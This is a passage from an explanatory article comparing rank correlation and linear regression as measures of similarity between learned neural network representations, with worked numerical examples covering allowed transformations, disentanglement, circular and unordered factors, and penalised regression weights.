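# Measures of similarity between learned neural representations: rank correlation versus linear predictability

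## What it means for two learned dimensions to match

Measures of representational similarity quantify how closely the internal representations of two neural networks agree when both process the same inputs. Researchers use them to test whether separately trained networks learn the same features, whether retraining a model would give the same description of its data, and whether a method has recovered known factors. Two kinds of measure are widely used to compare individual dimensions. Rank correlation measures how similarly two dimensions order the inputs. Linear predictability measures how well a weighted sum of one network's dimensions reproduces a dimension of the other. The two can disagree about the same pair of networks, and much of the disagreement comes from their different definitions of a match.

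Two networks with similar accuracy may still differ internally. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starting weights. The copies' accuracies on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, all lay between 58.65% and 58.84%. These scores don't show whether a unit that responds to faces in one copy has a counterpart in another.

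In the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2025) define a representation as the activations of one layer over a fixed set of inputs, arranged as a table with n rows, one per input, and d columns, one per neuron. These evaluation inputs need not be the data the networks learned from. A dimension is one column of this table, the response of a single neuron or latent unit to every evaluation input. It is easy to confuse with a row, the d numbers that a network assigns to one input, which much of the literature calls a latent vector or an embedding. Two networks with 10 and 12 units, run on the same 1,000 images, give 22 dimensions of 1,000 numbers each. The tables being compared may have different numbers of columns, but their rows must correspond to the same inputs in the same order.

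Matching the columns of two tables by position fails because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. If you swap two hidden neurons and swap their outgoing weights to match, the network still computes exactly the same function. Scale is often arbitrary too. The common activation function ReLU passes positive values through and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying a neuron's input by a positive constant and dividing its output by the same constant changes nothing downstream, as *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) illustrates.

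Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, add two complications from their own models, which learn to describe images with a few latent units. One trained copy may have a unit that rises with an object's size while the matching unit in another copy falls. A copy may also leave some units switched off, so that they carry almost no information about the input and there is nothing in them to match. Worse, a network may spread size and position over several units, so that no single unit represents size.

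In an invented example, four pictures each show a disc. Network A encodes the disc's radius in one dimension and its horizontal position in another. Networks B, C and D encode the same two quantities in other forms.

| Picture | A1 (radius) | A2 (position) | B1 = −2·A2 | B2 = 10·A1 | C1 = A1³ | C2 = 2^A2 | D1 = A1 + A2 | D2 = A1 − A2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | −6 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 4 | −2 |
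| 2 | 2 | 1 | −2 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 30 | 27 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | −6 | 40 | 64 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

### Pairing dimensions through a similarity matrix

The usual starting point for comparing two columns x and y is the Pearson correlation, a value from −1 to 1 for how close they come to a straight-line relation:

r(x, y) = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² )

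The sums run over the n inputs, and x̄ and ȳ are the column means. To compute the correlation, one subtracts each column's mean, multiplies the two columns entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the centred columns' lengths. If the columns have mean zero and length one, the correlation is their dot product, as Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance*. Li and colleagues chose correlation because it does not depend on the scale of the activations.

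In the table, A1 and B2 have a correlation of 1 because one is ten times the other. A1 and B1 have a correlation of zero because their four products, 3, −1, 1 and −3, sum to zero. A2 and B2 also have a correlation of zero. A comparison by position therefore shows no agreement between A and B, although they hold identical information in nearly identical form.

The remedy is to compute the similarity of every pair of dimensions and put the results in a similarity matrix, with one row for each dimension of the first network and one column for each dimension of the second. For A and B, the matrix has zeros on the diagonal and the values 1 and −1 elsewhere. Duan and colleagues take absolute values, so that a flipped dimension counts as a full match. For two first layers of 96 units each, like those Li and colleagues compared, the matrix has 9,216 cells.

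One-to-one matching turns the similarity matrix into a score by pairing each dimension of one network with a different dimension of the other so that total similarity is greatest. The number of possible pairings grows too fast to try them all (ten dimensions already allow 3,628,800), but standard algorithms find the best one quickly. A looser method, which Li and colleagues call semi-matching, pairs each dimension of the first network with the most similar dimension of the second and allows several to share the same partner.

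The two forms can give quite different results. Suppose A1 has similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 with the two dimensions of another network, and A2 has 0.8 and 0.1. Semi-matching pairs both with the first dimension, for an average of 0.85. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with the second dimension and A2 with the first, because 0.5 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1, and the average drops to 0.65. Li and colleagues describe how this could happen in practice. One network might use six filters to cover the range of human faces and another might use five. One-to-one matching then pairs five of the six filters well and the sixth with an almost unrelated filter.

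Semi-matching lets dimensions share a partner, so a wide enough layer will tend to look similar to everything. Khosla and Williams show this with two small networks that have nothing in common and a third, larger one that resembles both. Semi-matching scores each small network as a perfect match for the large one, but scores the small ones at zero against each other. The score also depends on which network's dimensions are assigned partners in the other. Khosla and Williams propose soft matching, which lets a dimension divide its weight among several partners but fixes the total weight that each dimension on either side gives and receives. This makes the score symmetric and usable for layers of unequal width.

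### Three classes of allowed transformation

So far we have assumed that reordering and rescaling should not count as differences. Whether other changes should count is a separate decision. An allowed transformation is a change to a representation that does not count as a difference under a given measure or theorem. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three standard classes of allowed transformations. In the formulas below, z = (z₁, …, z_d) is one row of the table, and the same function h applies to every row.

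The narrowest class is permutation with rescaling:

h(z) = P D z

Here P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries, and D is a diagonal matrix of non-zero constants, so each new dimension is one old dimension multiplied by a constant. Network B is network A after such a change, with the two columns swapped, one multiplied by −2 and the other by 10.

The next class allows a separate monotonic function on each dimension, that is, a function that always rises or always falls:

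h(z) = (h₁(z_π(1)), …, h_d(z_π(d)))

Here π is a reordering, and each h_j acts on a single old dimension. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a network that stores an electrical circuit's temperature T as tanh T and its resistance R as R³. Network C does something similar with the disc. Its first dimension is the cube of the radius, so its Pearson correlation with A1 is 0.95 rather than 1, but both dimensions rank the pictures in exactly the same order.

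The last class is any invertible linear mix, together with an added constant for each dimension:

h(z) = M z + b

M can be any invertible matrix. In network D, every dimension depends on both radius and position. Each has an absolute correlation of 0.75 with A1 and 0.67 with A2, and the best one-to-one matching averages 0.71. The radius and position can still be recovered exactly, because half of D1 + D2 is the radius and half of D1 − D2 is the position.

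Both wider classes include permutation with rescaling, but neither class contains the other. A weighted sum of columns generally can't turn a radius into its cube, and no function of the radius alone can give radius plus position. Two measures can therefore rank the same pairs of networks in opposite orders even when both are implemented correctly.

Choosing a similarity measure means choosing a class of transformations to ignore. Klabunde and colleagues say a measure should ignore exactly those transformations under which its user considers two representations equivalent. The average Pearson correlation after one-to-one matching tolerates permutation and rescaling of the dimensions. Replacing Pearson's coefficient with Spearman's, which is the same calculation on ranks, extends the tolerance to monotonic functions. Regression, scored by R² (the share of a dimension's variance that it explains),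 tolerates a linear mix of the dimensions it predicts from, so a high R² does not show whether the factors are in separate dimensions or mixed together. The choice between rank correlation and regression is therefore largely a choice of which transformations to ignore. Joshi and colleagues warn that a measure used outside its class gives systematically wrong scores, and that more evaluation inputs will not correct the error.

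Researchers disagree about which linear mixes of dimensions a similarity measure should ignore. Klabunde and colleagues recount an argument by Raghu and colleagues for ignoring every invertible linear mix, because the network's next linear layer could reverse it. Kornblith and colleagues replied that such mixes affect training, and that ignoring them makes all full-rank representations equivalent when there are more dimensions than inputs. They preferred to ignore only rotations and reflections, the linear mixes that preserve all distances between rows.

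### When single dimensions carry meaning

Whether a rotation should count as a difference depends on whether the individual axes have meaning. Klabunde and colleagues mention word representations in which each axis is a scale between opposites such as "bright" and "dark", and there it makes no sense to treat a rotated version as equivalent. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) notes that a single neuron carries no significant information if the representation is invariant to rotation. In that case, only the space that the neurons jointly span is worth comparing.

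An activation function can make individual axes meaningful. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) asked which invertible linear changes before an activation function have an equivalent linear change after it. With no activation function, all of them do. With ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately, only permutations with positive rescaling do. Mixing neurons fails because, for example, with the values 1 and −1, the ReLU of the sum is 0, while the sum of the ReLUs is 1. *Relative Representations* (2024) gives the same general form, a permutation times a diagonal matrix, for ReLU, GELU and the sigmoid.

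Godfrey and colleagues also checked that this matters in trained networks. They transformed one layer of a small image classifier, froze everything up to that layer and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy after a random permutation with rescaling than after a random rotation. In a second experiment, they counted the units in ResNet-50, a larger image network, that line up with human-labelled concepts. The count fell as they rotated the axes, but it did not fall in two other networks that had no activation function at the point of measurement. This is good evidence that the elementwise nonlinearity caused the alignment.

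Latent units can also acquire meaningful axes from the way a model is implemented. Duan and colleagues study variational autoencoders, which compress each input into a few latent units and rebuild the input from them. The goal is a disentangled representation, in which each dimension follows a single underlying factor such as size or position. The basic training objective does not favour such a representation, because the usual target distribution for the latents is the same in every direction. Duan and colleagues rely on an analysis by Rolinek and colleagues (2019), who traced disentanglement to the practice of approximating the latents as independent of one another. This pushes the decoder, the half that rebuilds the input, to separate factors according to how much each changes the picture. Copies of a model that disentangle should then differ only in the order and sign of their dimensions,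 whereas entangled copies differ by at least a rotation. Rolinek and colleagues had verified their explanation for only one model type, the β-VAE, so extending it to others required separate checks.

A language model's residual stream, the running vector to which each block adds its output, has no elementwise nonlinearity, so the argument from activation functions gives no reason to expect meaningful axes there. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested for such axes in 12 models from six families. They paired each unit of one model with its best-correlated unit in another, allowing units to share a partner, and measured the pairs' correlation on sentences not used for the pairing. Then they rotated one model's axes at random and repeated the procedure. With Pythia-160M, a small model, as the reference, the average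 correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25 after the rotation.

That is a tiny drop, though it appeared in all 12 pairs of models. It seems to come mostly from training. In a separate comparison of Pythia models, the advantage of the original axes was about 0.003 before training and 0.014 at the end. But a rotation fitted to maximise agreement did far better than the original axes. So a dimension of the residual stream is a little more than an arbitrary direction, and a low score from matching dimensions one at a time is weak evidence that two language models represent different things.

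## How rank correlation compares two dimensions

Rank correlation is a suitable measure if we consider networks A and C in the earlier table, which respectively store a disc's radius and the cube of that radius, to have learned the same thing. The most common version is Spearman's coefficient, which is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks.

### Spearman's coefficient

To compute it, sort the n values in the first column and give the smallest rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on up to n. Then do the same for the second column. If Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the two ranks of input i, and P̄ and Q̄ are the mean ranks, the coefficient is

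ρ = Σ (Pᵢ − P̄)(Qᵢ − Q̄) / √( Σ (Pᵢ − P̄)² · Σ (Qᵢ − Q̄)² )

Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a paper on vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output, gives this definition and notes two advantages over Pearson's coefficient. Outliers affect rank correlation less, and it detects monotonic relationships that aren't linear.

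If no value repeats within a column, a shorter formula gives the same answer. Both sets of ranks are then the whole numbers from 1 to n, so each sum of squares under the root equals n(n² − 1)/12. Let dᵢ = Pᵢ − Qᵢ be the difference between an input's two ranks. Expanding the square shows that Σ dᵢ² is twice that sum minus twice the numerator of ρ, and rearranging gives the version that Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, use for continuous data:

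ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / ( n(n² − 1) )

This short formula can give the wrong correlation when values repeat. Tied inputs each get the average of the ranks they would have occupied, so the disc's position column from the earlier table, 3, 1, 1, 3, gets the ranks 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 3.5. The radius has ranks 1, 2, 3, 4. The full formula gives a correlation of 0, while the short one gives 0.1. It is safer to apply the full formula to averaged ranks, especially for dimensions that are zero on most inputs, such as sparse autoencoder features.

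Spearman's coefficient does not change when a strictly increasing function g is applied to a column. If xᵢ is smaller than xⱼ, then g(xᵢ) is smaller than g(xⱼ), and equal values stay equal. The column therefore keeps the same ranks, and the coefficient depends only on ranks. *Geometric Stability* (2026) gives this proof for tables of distances between inputs, but the same steps hold for a column of activations. A strictly decreasing function turns every rank r into n + 1 − r. Applying it to one column changes the coefficient's sign but not its magnitude. The absolute value of the coefficient therefore stays the same under any strictly monotonic change to a single dimension.

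Some common functions, such as ReLU, never decrease but are not strictly increasing. ReLU maps all negative values to zero, which creates ties. For example, it turns −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 into 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, and the Spearman correlation between the two lists is 0.97 rather than 1.

### Five inputs on two scales

Suppose one network responds to five inputs with the values 1 to 5, and another responds to the same inputs with powers of ten.

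| Input | First network | Second network | Rank in both | Best straight-line prediction of the second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1,975 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 123 |
| 3 | 3 | 100 | 3 | 2,222 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,000 | 4 | 4,321 |
| 5 | 5 | 10,000 | 5 | 6,420 |

Every rank difference is zero, so Spearman's coefficient is 1. The products of the centred values sum to 20,988, and the centred columns have lengths 3.16 and 8,736. Pearson's correlation is that sum divided by the product of the lengths, which is 0.76. When a straight line predicts one dimension from one other, R² is the square of Pearson's correlation, which here is 0.58.

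The last column of the table shows the linear predictions that give the value of 0.58. The line predicts a large negative response to the first input and more than four times the true response to the fourth. If the pattern continues to ten inputs, with responses in the second network reaching a billion, the linear fit gets worse and Pearson's correlation drops to 0.57, while Spearman's is still 1. Taking the base-10 logarithm of the table's second column changes its values to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, and all three measures then equal 1.

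### Kendall's coefficient

Kendall's coefficient looks at pairs of inputs. A pair is concordant if both dimensions put its two inputs in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs, and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / ( n(n − 1)/2 )

The denominator of Kendall's coefficient is the total number of pairs. A variant called tau-b reduces it to account for ties. Applying a strictly increasing function to either dimension also leaves Kendall's coefficient unchanged, because it preserves the order of every pair.

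Spearman's coefficient penalizes one badly misplaced input more heavily than Kendall's does. Suppose the first dimension ranks five inputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the second ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. Spearman's coefficient is 0.9 and Kendall's is 0.8, since one of the ten pairs is discordant. If the second dimension instead ranks them 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, the last input moves from rank 5 to rank 1 and the other ranks each increase by one. Spearman's coefficient falls to 0 because it squares the last input's displacement of four places, while Kendall's falls to 0.2 because six of the ten pairs still agree.

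Xu and colleagues compared Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients on data drawn from a two-variable normal distribution, with and without outliers. They converted each coefficient into an estimate of the underlying Pearson correlation and compared the errors. For large samples, they recommend Kendall's. For small samples, they recommend Spearman's if the correlation is weak and Kendall's if it is strong. With outliers, they prefer Kendall's, although Spearman's has a slight advantage near zero correlation. They also consider computing time a disadvantage of Kendall's, because direct counting has to check every pair of inputs, about 50 million pairs for 10,000 inputs. This matters little now because algorithms based on sorting avoid most of that computation.

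Activations are often far from normal, so this advice applies only loosely to neural networks. A more practical concern is that the two coefficients are on different scales, so a threshold chosen for one is meaningless for the other. For normal data with a Pearson correlation of 0.8, the same formulas give a large-sample limit of 0.79 for Spearman's coefficient and an expected value of 0.59 for Kendall's.

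### The argument that only order matters

Duan and colleagues' method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), scores a trained model by how well its dimensions match those of retrained copies. One version fills the similarity matrix with Spearman coefficients. Duan and colleagues explain that they hope for a monotonic relation between two dimensions but do not want to assume a linear one, because "the geometry of the representational space is not crucial" to whether a representation is disentangled.

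Disentanglement concerns which factor lies on which axis, and the spacing of values along an axis doesn't affect that. By this argument, a measure should therefore require only a monotonic relation between matching dimensions.

The first premise is widely accepted. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) separates three properties that researchers have associated with disentangling. Modularity means that each dimension encodes at most one factor. Compactness means that a single dimension encodes each factor. Explicitness means that a linear transformation can recover the values of all the factors. Researchers agree on modularity, which Duan and colleagues call the key aspect. They disagree on compactness. Most methods and metrics of the time required it, but many researchers allowed a factor to occupy several dimensions.

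Higgins and colleagues agree with the second group. Their definition starts from transformations of the world, such as moving an object or changing its colour. A representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, each of which changes under only one kind of transformation. A subspace may have any number of dimensions and any choice of axes. By this definition, the premise should be that disentanglement concerns which factor sits in which *subspace*. The two versions of the premise are equivalent only when every subspace is one-dimensional.

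The same definition supports the second premise well, because it puts no condition on how a transformation acts inside its own subspace. A network that stores horizontal position as an exponential is as disentangled as one that stores it directly. But spacing can matter a good deal for using a representation. Higgins and colleagues define a stricter *linear* disentangled representation, in which each transformation acts on its subspace as a matrix, and they argue that an agent could learn how its world changes much more efficiently from such a representation. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) likewise says that many later tasks may benefit from the linear form.

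The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if we grant both premises. If only the assignment of factors to axes matters, then any recoding that keeps different values distinct should be harmless, even one that scrambles their order. Suppose one network encodes five sizes as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another encodes the same sizes, in the same order, as 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. Each dimension identifies the size perfectly and carries nothing else, yet Spearman's coefficient between the two dimensions is 0.3.

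If a factor is a single number in an interval, and both networks encode it continuously without giving two of its values the same activation, then the two dimensions must be monotonically related. This is because a continuous function on an interval that never takes the same value twice must either always rise or always fall. Duan and colleagues list among UDR's assumptions that the factors and their representations should be continuous, monotonic and scalar. They suggest that other kinds of factor would need a different similarity calculation.

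I think the argument is sound once it includes that condition. Its weakness is that quite ordinary factors fail to meet it.

### Factors that have no single order

The simplest relation that rank correlation misses is a U-shaped one. If one dimension takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and the other is its square, 4, 1, 0, 1, 4, the first determines the second exactly. Spearman's coefficient is still 0, because the falling half of the curve cancels the rising half. Kendall's and Pearson's coefficients are also 0. A score of 0 suggests that the two dimensions are unrelated, but a perfect score would be wrong too, because the second dimension doesn't preserve the sign of the first.

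The result also depends on which inputs the evaluation includes. If the same two networks are evaluated on inputs where the first dimension runs from −1 to 3 instead, its squares are 1, 0, 1, 4 and 9, and Spearman's coefficient rises to 0.82.

Circular factors cause trouble even when no information is lost. Hue runs from red through green and blue back to red, and an object that turns through 360 degrees ends where it began. A network that puts such a factor on one axis has to cut the circle somewhere. If two networks cut it in different places, their dimensions agree on the order of most neighbouring values but disagree about which ones come first. For many evenly spaced angles, moving the cut by a fraction f of the circle gives

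ρ = 1 − 6f(1 − f)

The rank correlation is −0.13 when two networks' cuts are a quarter of a circle apart and −0.5 when they are half a circle apart. Taking absolute values makes the second pair appear to match better, even though its cuts are farther apart.

A network can avoid cutting the hue circle by using two dimensions. Higgins and colleagues give the example of a grid world in which an object moves and changes hue. They represent each hue as a point on a circle, with the cosine and sine of the hue angle as its coordinates. But the position of red on the circle is arbitrary. If a second network's circle is rotated by 45 degrees relative to the first, each of its two dimensions has an absolute Spearman correlation of 0.69 with each dimension of the first. No pairing of dimensions is better than any other, although both networks represent hue perfectly and each dimension of one network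 is an exact weighted sum of the other's two dimensions.

Suppose instead that the second network stores hue as a single angle from 0 to 360 degrees. The cosine falls and then rises over that range, so its rank correlation with the angle is 0, while the sine's rank correlation is 0.75 in absolute value. Both the single angle and the cosine-sine pair satisfy Higgins and colleagues' definition.

When categories have no natural order, the rank correlation between two dimensions depends on the order in which each network happens to arrange them, even if both networks separate them equally well. Suppose a set of images shows three shapes in equal numbers, and each network gives each shape its own activation on one dimension. Of the six possible orders for the second network, two (the first network's order and its reverse) give an absolute Spearman correlation of 1, and the other four give 0.5.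 If both networks' orders are arbitrary, the average is 0.67.

Some factors cannot fit on one axis. For example, turning an object 90 degrees about the x axis and then 90 degrees about the y axis leaves it in a different orientation from the same turns in the opposite order. For this reason, Higgins and colleagues conclude that rotations about the three axes cannot be separate factors and must share one subspace. *Learning Group Structure and Disentangled Representations of Dynamical Environments* (2020) reports this in a model trained on an environment with an object that could rotate in three dimensions and change colour around a circle. The model learned a five-dimensional representation in which all the rotations acted on the same three dimensions, the fewest that can represent them. Another copy of the model could use different axes within that three-dimensional space and be just as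 disentangled, but comparing the two copies dimension by dimension would show only partial matches.

Duan and colleagues accept that three-dimensional rotation does not fit in one dimension. They also point out that colour has several equally valid descriptions, such as hue, saturation and value, or amounts of red, green and blue. Two networks that used different descriptions would match poorly when compared dimension by dimension. UDR therefore works only if copies of one model, trained on the same data, converge on the same description, as Duan and colleagues expect.

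These cases are common in the benchmarks used to test UDR. dSprites, a set of images of one flat shape, has five factors, including shape, which is unordered, and rotation through the full circle. In 3D Shapes, which shows an object in a room, three of the six factors are circular hues and a fourth is shape. (Rotation there covers only 60 degrees, so it has a natural order.) A low Spearman coefficient for a particular dimension may therefore come from the factor being circular or unordered. The resulting model rankings can still be right, since averaging over many dimensions can limit the effect of a few that the score handles badly.

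### What ranks protect against, and what they lose

The main practical advantage of rank correlation is that extreme values affect it less. Suppose two dimensions have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 2, 4, 1, 3 on four inputs. Pearson's and Spearman's coefficients are both 0. If both dimensions respond to a fifth input with 100, Pearson's coefficient rises to 0.999, Spearman's to 0.5 and Kendall's to 0.4. The one input still has a large effect on the two rank correlations, but changing the 100 to a million would not raise them further.

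Xu and colleagues analysed the same problem for large samples. They mixed normal data with a small share of points that have a much greater spread and possibly a different correlation. As that spread grows, Pearson's coefficient tends to the correlation of the outliers alone, however small their share. The rank coefficients change only slightly. If 1% of the points are uncorrelated outliers and the rest have a correlation of 0.8, their formulas give a Spearman coefficient of about 0.76, compared with 0.79 without outliers, and a Kendall coefficient of 0.58, compared with 0.59.

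Ranks also remove unwanted distortions that preserve the order of values. Xu and colleagues mention sensors that distort the true signal nonlinearly without changing its order. An activation function such as the sigmoid, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, does the same to a neuron's values. Comparing one network's values before the sigmoid with another's after it would lower Pearson's correlation but not Spearman's.

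On clean normal data, these protections make estimates of the correlation modestly less precise. For large samples, Xu and colleagues divide the variance of the estimate from Pearson's coefficient by the variance of the estimate from each rank coefficient. The ratio is 0.91 for both when the true correlation is 0, and falls to 0.69 for Spearman's and 0.83 for Kendall's as the correlation approaches 1. For strongly related dimensions, Spearman's coefficient therefore needs about 1.4 times as many inputs as Pearson's to reach the same precision.

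The loss is more serious when the magnitudes carry the information. In the five-input example, the step from 1 to 10 and the step from 1,000 to 10,000 both count as one rank. But the network's next layer multiplies these activations by its weights, so the second step changes the products a thousand times as much as the first. Two dimensions with a Spearman correlation of 1 may therefore have very different effects on later layers, and replacing one with the other could ruin the network's output unless something also converts the scale.

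Rank correlation can also miss a match that magnitudes would reveal. Suppose two dimensions respond strongly to the same 10 inputs out of 1,000 and fluctuate slightly and independently on the other 990. Pearson's correlation is close to 1, because the 10 strong responses account for almost all the variance. Spearman's is only about 0.03, because ranking spreads the small fluctuations evenly over ranks 1 to 990, where they count for far more than the 10 inputs on which the dimensions agree. If the dimensions detect a rare feature, those 10 inputs may be the only ones that matter.

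## How linear regression compares one dimension with many

Rank correlation compares dimensions one pair at a time, so it finds only partial agreement when one network's dimensions are weighted sums of another's, as with the rotated hue circles. Linear regression finds such sums by using all the dimensions of one network as predictors and computing the weighted sum that comes closest to a single dimension of the other. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) calls the network that supplies the predictors the source and the network whose dimensions are predicted the target.

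### Least squares, ridge and Lasso

Let yᵢ be the target dimension's response to input i, and let xᵢⱼ be the response of source dimension j to the same input. The prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum:

ŷᵢ = w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼ xᵢⱼ

Ordinary least squares chooses the weights that minimise the squared error over the n inputs:

L(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

The factor of ½ has no effect on the best weights and only simplifies later formulas. R² compares the remaining error with the target's total variation:

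R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means the regression does no better than always predicting the mean. Researchers usually compute R² on inputs not used for fitting, because a regression with many predictors can fit noise. On those inputs, R² can be negative.

Ridge regression and Lasso add a penalty on the size of the weights:

Ridge: L(w) + (λ/2) Σⱼ wⱼ²

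Lasso: L(w) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which does not apply to the constant w₀. With λ = 0, ridge and lasso both reduce to least squares. Ridge adds almost no penalty for a weight that is already small, so it shrinks weights without removing them. Lasso adds the same penalty for every unit of weight, so a predictor that reduces the error too little gets a weight of exactly zero.

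To compare whole representations, one repeats the regression for every target dimension and combines the results. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) divides the total squared error across all dimensions by their total variation. This weights each target dimension by its variance, whereas averaging the separate R² values weights them equally. Kornblith and colleagues knew of no earlier use of linear regression to measure the similarity of two neural networks, although neuroscientists were already using it to compare networks with brains.

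### When regression differs from pairwise correlation

Suppose that there is only one predictor, and that both it and the target are standardised, meaning that each has mean 0 and variance 1. If r is their Pearson correlation, the mean squared error for a weight w is

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w xᵢ)² = 1 − 2wr + w²

The error is smallest when the weight w equals the correlation r. It is then 1 − r², so R² = r². Regression on a single dimension therefore adds no information to Pearson's coefficient, and the two methods differ only when the regression can combine dimensions.

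If the predictors are uncorrelated with one another, R² is the sum of their squared correlations with the target. This need not hold when predictors are correlated. Suppose one source dimension is the target plus independent noise of equal variance, and a second is the noise alone. By itself, the first dimension gives an R² of 0.5. The second has no correlation with the target, so its entry in a similarity matrix would be zero, but adding it to the regression raises R² to 1, because subtracting it from the first leaves only the target.

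The standard example of the difference is a rotation. Let one network have two independent Gaussian dimensions a and b, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the other have the same two rotated by 45 degrees (with one sign flipped):

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The Pearson correlation between a and u is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the correlations for the other three pairs have the same absolute value. For normal data, Spearman's coefficient is (6/π) arcsin(r/2), which gives 0.69. Neither way of pairing the dimensions gives a better match. But a = (u + v)/√2 and b = (u − v)/√2, so linear regression gives an R² of 1 whether it predicts a and b from u and v or the reverse.

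The table shows how well three different sources match the target a. The third source stores the cubes of a and b.

| Source dimensions | Best Pearson | Best Spearman | R² | Weights on standardised dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| a³ and b³ | 0.77 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 and 0 |

Rank correlation gives a perfect score to the cubes and a lower one to the rotation, while R² does the opposite. For rotations, the gap between the two measures grows with the number of dimensions. A rotation can spread *a* evenly over 100 dimensions, so that each has a correlation of only 0.1 with *a*, but R² for predicting *a* from all 100 together is still 1.

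The first two rows also show the difference between two easily confused uses of regression. R² measures whether the information in a target dimension is linearly available anywhere in the source, and it is 1 in both rows. The weights show which source dimensions carry that information. One dimension carries all of it in the first row, and two dimensions share it equally in the second.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), an example of the first use, reports ridge regressions from a whole layer of an image network to single dimensions of VICE, a model fitted to people's choices of the odd one out among pictures. The R² values measure how much of each VICE dimension is present in the layer, but not whether any single unit represents it. The DCI disentanglement score and one version of UDR depend on the regression weights instead.

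### Reading the weights

A raw weight depends on the units of its source dimension. If you multiply a source dimension by 10, least squares divides its weight by 10 and R² stays the same. A large raw weight may therefore just mean that a dimension has small values. With a penalty, rescaling changes R² too. A dimension on a tenth of the original scale needs ten times the weight to have the same effect, which makes its penalty ten times as large under Lasso and a hundred times as large under ridge. Standardising every source dimension first removes these differences. Each weight is then the change in the prediction when one source dimension rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. If the target is standardised too, this change is measured in standard deviations of the target.

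Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, likewise call appropriate normalisation crucial when an absolute-value penalty is used to make a learned representation sparse. Otherwise a model can lower the penalty by shrinking all its latent values and enlarging the weights applied to them, without making the representation sparser.

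However, standardising gives a nearly inactive dimension, even one whose small fluctuations are mostly noise, the same variance as a strongly active one. Kornblith and colleagues argue that scale is informative, because the activations of networks trained from different random initial weights vary most in similar directions.

Correlated predictors cause a problem that standardising can't fix. Suppose the target correlates at 0.80 with one source dimension and 0.78 with another, and the two dimensions correlate at 0.98 with each other. The results below use λ = 0.1 for the penalised methods.

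| Method | Weight on first dimension | Weight on second dimension | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.64 |
| Ridge | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Lasso | 0.70 | 0 | 0.63 |

All three methods predict about equally well, but their weights suggest very different locations for the information. Least squares assigns a negative weight to a dimension that rises with the target. Ridge splits the weight between the near-duplicates, and Lasso gives it all to one of them. If another sample of inputs reversed the correlations of 0.80 and 0.78, Lasso would move its whole weight to the second dimension. A dimension with zero weight in Lasso may therefore still carry the information, but it adds too little to what the chosen dimensions already supply.

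The strength of the penalty, λ, also matters. When the predictors are uncorrelated and standardised, ridge divides each correlation rⱼ by 1 + λ. Lasso moves each correlation towards zero by λ, and sets it to zero if its absolute value is smaller than λ.

These formulas show that rotating the source's axes lowers the R² of Lasso but not of ridge. With λ = 0.5, ridge predicts a with an R² of 0.89 whether the axes are original or rotated. Lasso reaches 0.75 with the original axes but only 0.50 with the rotated ones, because it then needs two weights and both are penalized. At λ = 0.8, its R² is 0.36 with the original axes and 0 with the rotated ones. Lasso with a strong penalty therefore gives a higher score when dimensions correspond one to one, which makes it a compromise between free regression and pairwise matching.

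Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove a related result for autoencoders trained on the differences between pairs of texts. They assume that a language model encodes concepts linearly and that different pairs change sufficiently varied sets of concepts. Under these assumptions, accurate reconstruction is enough to recover the changes in the concepts up to an invertible linear mix. If the number of non-zero latent values is also limited, the changes are recovered up to reordering and rescaling, because any other mix would make them less sparse on average.

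Researchers tend to choose λ by how well the regression predicts. Khosla and Williams, for example, tried eight values between 0.0001 and 10,000 on separate validation data. This is sensible for estimating R², but a penalty that gives good predictions may still give misleading weights, because regressions with almost the same R² can have very different weights, as the table of correlated predictors shows.

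### Why the direction of prediction matters

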